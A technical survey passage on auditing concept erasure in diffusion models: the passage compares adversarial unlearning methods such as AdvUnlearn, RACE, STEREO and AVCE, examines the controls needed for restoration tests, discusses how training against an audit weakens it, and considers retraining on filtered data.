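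Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, came closest to such a control, though with image classifiers, not diffusion models. They took a network pretrained on a large image collection and trained it to sort pictures into ten classes. They then applied twelve unlearning methods to one class, such as birds, and used a sparse autoencoder to restore the features for that class. One method started again from the pretrained network and trained it on only the other nine classes. That network never learned to label birds, and its accuracy on them was 0%. Restoring the features raised this accuracy to between 96% and nearly 100%, depending on the layer.

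Their explanation is that the network learned what birds look like during pretraining and the later training never removed this knowledge. That is plausible, since the large collection contains birds. But the result also shows that the test can be strongly positive for a network whose later training did not include the class. An auditor who used this network as the standard for successful unlearning would have to accept nearly 100% restoration as a pass.

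The restoration was also very strong. It changes a feature's value $z$ in the edited model by a multiple of the difference from the original model's value:

$$z' = z_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{edited}})$$

Jang and colleagues describe the changed features as matching the original model, but they match only when $\alpha = 1$, and the experiment used $\alpha = 10$. If the original value is 2.0 and the edited one is 0.2, this gives $0.2 + 10 \times 1.8 = 18.2$, about nine times the original. The original values also come from the same test picture, so the original network has in effect already recognised the bird. SAE-Audit supplies less information from the original network because it uses one average direction for all test cases. Jang and colleagues report no random direction for comparison either, so it is hard to tell how much of the restoration depended on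 the chosen features.

Their negative results need similar care. They count the 0% accuracy after EU-K, a method that resets some layers, as effective deletion. But layers restarted from random weights may have no learned response to the original network's features. Accuracy would then stay at 0% even if other layers still distinguished birds from everything else.

In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained diffusion models on pictures of two overlapping coloured shapes, with captions such as "a red circle behind a blue triangle", and varied how often each shape or colour appeared. They then kept the weights fixed and optimised a vector that steered the model towards a chosen combination, adding it either to the text embedding or to the narrowest layer of the U-Net.

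Steering often worked where prompts failed, but its success dropped sharply once a concept appeared in less than about 1% of the training pictures. This suggests that successful steering usually depends on the concept having appeared in training. But steering through the text embedding still worked more than half the time for a shape that had never appeared in the requested position, because the model could transfer the shape from other positions. An edited model might likewise use what it learned from pictures of dogs and foxes to produce a cat, even if it no longer stored the concept of a cat.

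These experiments don't replace the missing control, because their steering vectors were optimised on pictures of the target, which supply more information than SAE-Audit's average differences. The auditor could run a direct test with the mascot from the earlier negative controls, provided they keep copies of the model from before it learned the mascot, after it learned it and after the erasure. The auditor would take the direction from the copy that can draw the mascot and add it at the same strength to the erased copy and to the copy that never learned the mascot. The copies share most of their weights, so a feature should mean roughly the same thing in each.

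If the mascot appeared about equally often in images from the erased model and the untaught model, the direction would be supplying nearly all the information about the mascot. A much higher rate in the erased model would mean that it had kept some information about the mascot that the untaught model never had. The auditor should also try several strengths on both models, because a direction that fails in the untaught model at one strength might work at a higher one.

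## Repairing a failed erasure and auditing it again

An edited model can fail its audit in several ways, and each needs a different repair. The engineer should usually return to the original weights and erase the concept again, because a second edit on top of the first leaves the first edit's damage in place. Patching the edited model can also undo the erasure. In the two-number example of UCE, training on foxes and sofas restored the erased concept of cats.

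| What the audit found | What to check first | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts still produce the concept | Whether anyone has shown that the method works on this model and this number of concepts | Train longer or harder, or change the method |
| New wording or an optimised text vector brings it back | Whether the same test also produces an untaught mascot | Add descriptions to the target, and train against the inputs that work |
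| A half-finished or partly covered picture brings it back | Whether the supplied part alone sets off the detector | Edit the image layers as well as the text layers |
| Added activations bring it back | Whether the same direction works in a model that never learned the concept | If it doesn't, edit the layers that respond to it |
| Other concepts have got worse | Which neighbours lost most | Erase less strongly, retain those neighbours by name, or choose a closer replacement |

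When an erasure first fails, longer training can reduce the failures but may not eliminate them. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), language model agents proposed about ten ways each erased concept might return, then tried them. After 100 epochs of ESD training, 69% of the proposals exposed at least one failure. After 500 epochs, 39% still did. Since stronger ESD training also damages images of ordinary objects, switching to another method may do less damage than training longer.

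If a model produces the erased concept when activations are added, that is the weakest reason to repair it, because the added direction may supply the concept itself. Without the control in the table, an engineer could damage the model by repairing an erasure that hadn't failed.

### Training against the inputs that work

If a new text input brings the concept back, the engineer can erase that input too, then search for another and repeat. RECE does this with a formula. Other methods do it during fine-tuning, an approach called adversarial training. An early example, *Receler* (2023), trains small added modules against prompts that restore the concept and uses a penalty to confine the modules' effect to the target's visual features.

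Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, present AdvUnlearn, which builds the search into ESD. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the edited ones and $c$ for the concept's prompt, each update first looks for the input

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c'\text{ near }c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

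This is the input near $c$ that makes the edited model behave most like the original model when someone asks for the concept. The update then changes the weights to reduce

$$L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta',c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,r)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,r)\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term erases the input just found. The second keeps the model's predictions unchanged for retained prompts $r$, which come from a list of 243 prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the name of an everyday object.

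The second term is there because the search alone did a lot of damage. Zhang and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a separate automated search to find prompts that restored it:

| Method | Part trained | Searches that restored nudity | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | U-Net | 43% | 26.5 |
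| The same with retained prompts | U-Net | 65% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 4% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21% | 19.3 |

In the U-Net, using the retained prompts repaired most of the damage but also removed most of the gain in robustness. Training the text encoder instead worked much better. The final model's FID is almost as good as ESD's, but its CLIP score on everyday captions is 29.0, compared with 30.2 for ESD and 31.1 for the original model, so it follows ordinary prompts less closely.

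To build the list of retained prompts, a language model removes every prompt it classifies as related to the target. If the target is "church", this could exclude mosques and bell towers, the neighbouring concepts that erasure is most likely to damage. An engineer can fix this gap by adding prompts for the neighbours named in the specification.

Each of AdvUnlearn's 1,000 updates includes a 30-step search and takes 79 seconds on one graphics card, or about 22 hours in total. A one-step search cuts the total to under three and a half hours, but the later search for prompts succeeds 29% of the time instead of 21%.

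AdvUnlearn trains only the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can pair that network with the original encoder. This may not matter on a hosted service, where users don't have the weights, but in a downloadable model AdvUnlearn can at most suppress the concept.

One practical advantage of the separate encoder is that other models can use it. When Zhang and colleagues moved it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate of the search fell from 96% to 16%. In DreamShaper, a further fine-tuned model, the rate fell only from 90% to 61%. Each combination of encoder and model therefore needs its own audit.

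#### RACE and STEREO

*R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) reduces the computation needed for the search by using a single noise level. Its method, RACE, looks for a small shift $\delta$ to the concept's embedding $c$ that makes the model generate the concept again, changing no entry by more than 0.1. It then trains the U-Net to output ESD's usual target when given $c+\delta$ instead of $c$, which erases a small region around the word's embedding.

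The region can include parts of other concepts. The next table compares plain ESD with RACE on three objects and one style:

| Target | Prompt searches that restored it | FID on everyday captions | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 68% → 38% | 19.7 → 23.9 | 57% → 53% |
| Golf ball | 16% → 6% | 20.6 → 25.4 | 45% → 35% |
| Parachute | 60% → 38% | 19.7 → 26.4 | 57% → 41% |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% → 4% | 19.2 → 20.7 | Not reported |

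Van Gogh's style cost least. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because ESD edits only cross-attention for styles and other layers for objects.

A penalty on changes to the weights was meant to recover some of the image quality lost with RACE. For nudity, it removed 15 of the 33 percentage points that RACE had gained over ESD, but reversed only 0.7 points of the 6.3-point increase in FID. Erasing three related words as well reduced the hardest search's success rate only from 47% to 46%, and worsened FID from 25.2 to 31.0.

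*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for inputs that restore the concept from the final erasure. The first stage uses adversarial training to find those inputs. The second erases the concept in one round of fine-tuning, with an anchor concept in the objective to limit damage to the model. Damage from the first stage needn't carry over, because the model it produces is used only for the search.

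STEREO resists optimised text vectors much better than AdvUnlearn does. *BARRIER* (2026) compared the two on nudity. Against AdvUnlearn, a search over prompts succeeded 3.4% of the time and an optimised text vector succeeded 66.3% of the time. Against STEREO, both rates were 4.2%. Zhang and colleagues' own rates for AdvUnlearn are 21% and 39%, so the figures depend heavily on the test's settings. *SuMa* (2025) likewise finds that AdvUnlearn and RACE fail the vector test and that STEREO passes it but reduces image quality.

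That drawback also appeared in Lu and colleagues' tests, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that STEREO and another method trained for robustness significantly degrade the concepts they should preserve. SuMa is intended to reduce this problem by replacing the target with a closer concept. It maps the region of text inputs for the target onto the region for that concept, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck.

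### AVCE

All of this training concerns text. A model can resist every text input and still finish a picture of a church that another model has started, as STEREO did in about a fifth of pictures. Deng and colleagues designed AVCE, published in October 2026, to repair this failure by also editing the image layers. AVCE works in three stages.

**Locating the weak region.** Ten searches per concept look for text inputs that lie far from the concept's embedding $c$ but produce nearly the same noise predictions. The search objective also tests each candidate with the attention shares fixed to those of the original word, which favours inputs that contribute the concept's content over those that merely redirect attention. The method subtracts $c$ from each successful input to get a displacement $\delta_k$, finds the main direction $u$ of these displacements, and defines an anchor:

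$$c^*=c+\left(\max_k\lVert\delta_k\rVert\right)u$$

Suppose two searches give displacements of $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Their main direction is $(1,0)$ and their maximum length is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, so the anchor lies at $c+(3.16,0)$, a point that neither search visited. Deng and colleagues call the anchor the weakest point in the region, but the procedure doesn't check that it produces the concept. AVCE also runs its searches only on the original model, before any edit, so unlike RECE and AdvUnlearn, it doesn't search the edited model for whatever the last edit missed.

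**Editing attention in closed form.** For cross-attention, AVCE uses a formula like UCE's, with the anchor in place of the concept's embedding and an extra term that weakens the response along every direction the searches found. For self-attention, it needs image features instead of text. It runs the network with and without the concept's prompt and notes where the output of cross-attention changes. It then averages the image features there, giving most weight to the positions that change most. This produces one vector $v_i$ per concept and layer, and the key and value matrices become

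$$W'=W\left(I+\frac{\kappa}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_iv_i^\top\right)^{-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of concepts and $\kappa$ is 1 in the experiments.

With a single concept, "cat", and $v=(3,0)$, the edited layer treats a feature along the first axis as if it were a tenth as strong, because $1/(1+9)=0.1$. A feature along the second axis keeps its full strength. If foxes have the features $(0.8,0.6)$, the layer responds as if they were $(0.08,0.6)$, so the edit also weakens its response to foxes. Dividing by $N$ also weakens the edit as the list of concepts grows. For ten concepts whose vectors have the same length and lie at right angles to each other, the factor is $1/(1+0.9)\approx0.53$ instead of 0.1.

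**Fine-tuning with audit losses.** AVCE runs another 500 updates, alternating between self-attention and cross-attention. When training self-attention, it temporarily restores the original cross-attention weights and trains the image layers to make the same prediction for "cat" as for the empty prompt. This is meant to stop the word from having any effect even if the original connection from text to image returns. AVCE does the same for the anchor, and a heavily weighted loss term keeps predictions for everyday prompts close to the original model's.

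This loss comes closer to the image layers than ESD's does, but it still doesn't directly reward removal. It compares the edited network's predictions with and without the word, so it is already zero if the network completes a half-finished cat equally well in both cases.

#### What the results support

On SDXL, AVCE erased ten object classes at once and cut recognition of the target from 87.23% to 8.15%. The target was still recognized in about 400 of the 5,000 pictures (500 per class), and automated prompt searches raised the rate to between 14.5% and 17.2%. On FLUX, recognition fell from 89.45% to 16.32%, while every other method left it above 75%. These are large improvements, but the umbrella specification above allowed no detections in 600 pictures, and AVCE's SDXL model would produce about 49 in that many.

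Erasing one concept from SDXL took 15 minutes and erasing 20 took 17, so the repair is cheap to repeat.

The paper's main claim is that, compared with the strongest alternative, AVCE reduces the success of prompt searches by a factor of 4.92 and improves audit scores by a factor of 3.84. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but both numbers match the ratios between summed results for AVCE and STEREO on SDXL. Six success rates, three for objects and three for nudity, add up to 434.4 for STEREO and 88.3 for AVCE, a ratio of 4.92. The Concept Retrieval Scores (CRS) for objects, nudity and styles add up to 2.46 for AVCE and 0.64 for STEREO, a ratio of 3.84.

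STEREO is a poor baseline here because its SDXL model had already failed the test with ordinary prompts, so much of the factor of 4.92 comes from comparing AVCE with an erasure that hadn't worked. When Lu and colleagues erased concepts one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, STEREO's rate for ordinary prompts was 0%. Deng and colleagues ran the other methods' official code with the recommended settings, which may not suit SDXL or erasing ten targets at once.

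The factor of 3.84 is even harder to interpret, because the appendix describes CRS as the similarity between the finished picture and the original model's picture of the concept, yet treats a high score as success. By that description, a model that restored the church perfectly would get the best score. AVCE also did better on the other audit score, the Concept Confidence Score (CCS), which doesn't have this problem.

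The audit itself was fairly demanding. It added noise to pictures of the concept up to 60% of the way through the noise levels, where the picture still has a weight of about 0.4 on the usual schedule, and had the edited model finish them with an empty prompt. If AVCE's model turned such visible churches into something else, its image layers had changed a good deal. Whether they had lost churches in particular is another matter. The same test on noisy pictures of castles would show whether the model spoils every half-finished building, and the paper doesn't report one. (The scores are averages over six guidance scales. With an empty prompt the guidance term is zero, so all six should give the same picture.)

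AVCE did nearly as well as the other usable methods on everyday captions. But the paper has no measurements for neighbouring concepts, such as trombones when French horns are erased, and editing self-attention puts these concepts at particular risk.

The evaluation of AVCE also lacks an ablation, which would remove one component at a time, so readers can't tell whether the gains come from the anchor, the self-attention edit or the fine-tuning. The most useful test would leave self-attention unedited, because the argument for AVCE is that this edit removes what other methods leave behind.

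### When the audit becomes part of the training

Deng and colleagues say they use the audit's signal in the erasure procedure as well as for evaluation. The published losses contain neither CRS nor CCS, so AVCE doesn't train directly on those scores. But its stages target the ability that the audit measures, so a good result on that audit is weaker evidence than the same result from a method designed without the audit.

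A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker. Suppose 30% of the models that reach an audit have really lost the concept, and 90% of those pass. If 20% of the models that merely hide the concept also pass, then the share of passing models that have lost it is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2}\approx66\%$$

If developers learn to train against the audit, so that 80% of the models that hide the concept pass, the share of passing models that have actually erased it drops to 33%. That is hardly higher than the share among all models before the test.

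The methods above tend to resist the kind of attack they were trained against better than other kinds. AdvUnlearn trains against altered prompts, and a search over prompts restored churches in 6% of cases, but a fitted text vector restored them in 36%. STEREO resists fitted vectors but does worse against tests that use half-finished pictures. *BARRIER* notes that low rates in its own comparison are to be expected from methods trained directly against such tests. In *DSS* (2026), a defence that steers the model at run time leaked more when its own developers designed tests around its mechanism.

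The remedy is a test of a different kind, which the developer hasn't seen and someone else runs. A new list of prompts isn't different enough for a model trained on altered prompts. The held-back test should change an input that the repair never touched:

| Repair | Evidence that the repair weakens | Suitable held-back test |
|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn, RACE | Searches over prompts and nearby text vectors | Half-finished pictures, added noise |
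| STEREO | Searches over prompts, fitted text vectors | Half-finished pictures, added noise |
| AVCE | Fitted text vectors, half-finished pictures | Added noise, activation directions, harmless fine-tuning |

AVCE's paper reports no such test. Other teams developed the three prompt searches, but Deng and colleagues ran them themselves, and all three act through text. They say they have not tested other ways of examining the network's internals, searches designed around the anchor, or recovery by fine-tuning. Until another group runs some of these tests, AVCE has strong results for suppression, but the only evidence that it does more than suppress the concept comes from its developers.

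#### Running the second audit

The second audit has to repeat all of the first, because a repair can break something that worked before. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) tests direct prompts, paraphrases, neighbouring concepts and three kinds of automated search, and measures how well the model keeps its other abilities. An auditor would add the tests on partially denoised images and noise, and check that any concepts erased for earlier requests are still erased.

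If the auditor sends the developer the images that failed a held-back test, the developer can train against them, and passing that test later is weaker evidence that the concept has been erased. It is safer for the auditor to return only the verdict and the type of failure, and to keep another test in reserve.

Even pass/fail verdicts leak information over many rounds. If a model that hides the concept has a 20% chance of passing by luck, and the developer submits five independently repaired versions that all still hide it, the probability that at least one passes is $1-0.8^5\approx67\%$. The final report should therefore include the number of versions that failed before one passed.

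### Retraining on filtered data

The alternative to repairing an edit is to train a new model on data filtered to exclude the concept. This removes the usual worry that traces of the concept remain hidden in the model, but only if the filter works.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 was retrained on data from which its makers had filtered sexual images, but it can still generate nudity. Gong and colleagues ran it on the 4,703 prompts also used to test ESD and RECE, and a detector found 485 exposed body parts, compared with 646 for version 1.4. Without feet, bellies and armpits, the counts were 191 and 304, a reduction of 37%. ESD-u brought the same count down to 33 without retraining. The two versions of Stable Diffusion differ in more than their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

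Part of the explanation is probably the number of pictures the filter misses. If 1 million of 100 million training pictures contain umbrellas and the filter catches 95% of them, 50,000 remain, which is plenty for a model to learn from. A stricter filter catches more umbrellas but also discards more pictures of garden parasols and rainy streets, so retraining can weaken concepts the model should keep.

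Even if a filter removed every example of the concept from the training data, the model could still assemble the concept from parts. Small models trained on coloured shapes did this when they drew a shape in a position where it had never appeared in their training data. Users can also teach the model the concept afterwards with a LoRA.

Retraining is too expensive for most requests. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $300,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, and the next removal request would require another run. Retraining makes more sense for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway and can filter the training data for every known request at once.

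Retraining has a second use that needs far less computing. A small model trained without umbrellas can show how a network behaves when it has never learned the concept. The engineer trains two small models on the same collection, one with the umbrella pictures and one without, erases umbrellas from the first, and puts all three versions through the same recovery test. If the test restores umbrellas at rates of $r_o$ in the model before erasure, $r_e$ after it and $r_n$ in the model that never saw them, the share of the learned ability that the erasure left in place is roughly

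$$\frac{r_e-r_n}{r_o-r_n}$$

With rates of 78%, 30% and 15%, the result is $(30-15)/(78-15)=15/63\approx24\%$. Without the third model, the engineer would have compared 30% with zero and counted umbrellas produced by the test itself as failures of the erasure.

The engineer needs several models of each kind, because models trained from different random starting weights vary. A text encoder like Stable Diffusion's is trained separately on captioned pictures, which will have included umbrellas. Unless the engineer also retrains the encoder without them, the third model's vector for "umbrella" will come from a network that has learned what umbrellas look like, even though the third model itself has never drawn one.
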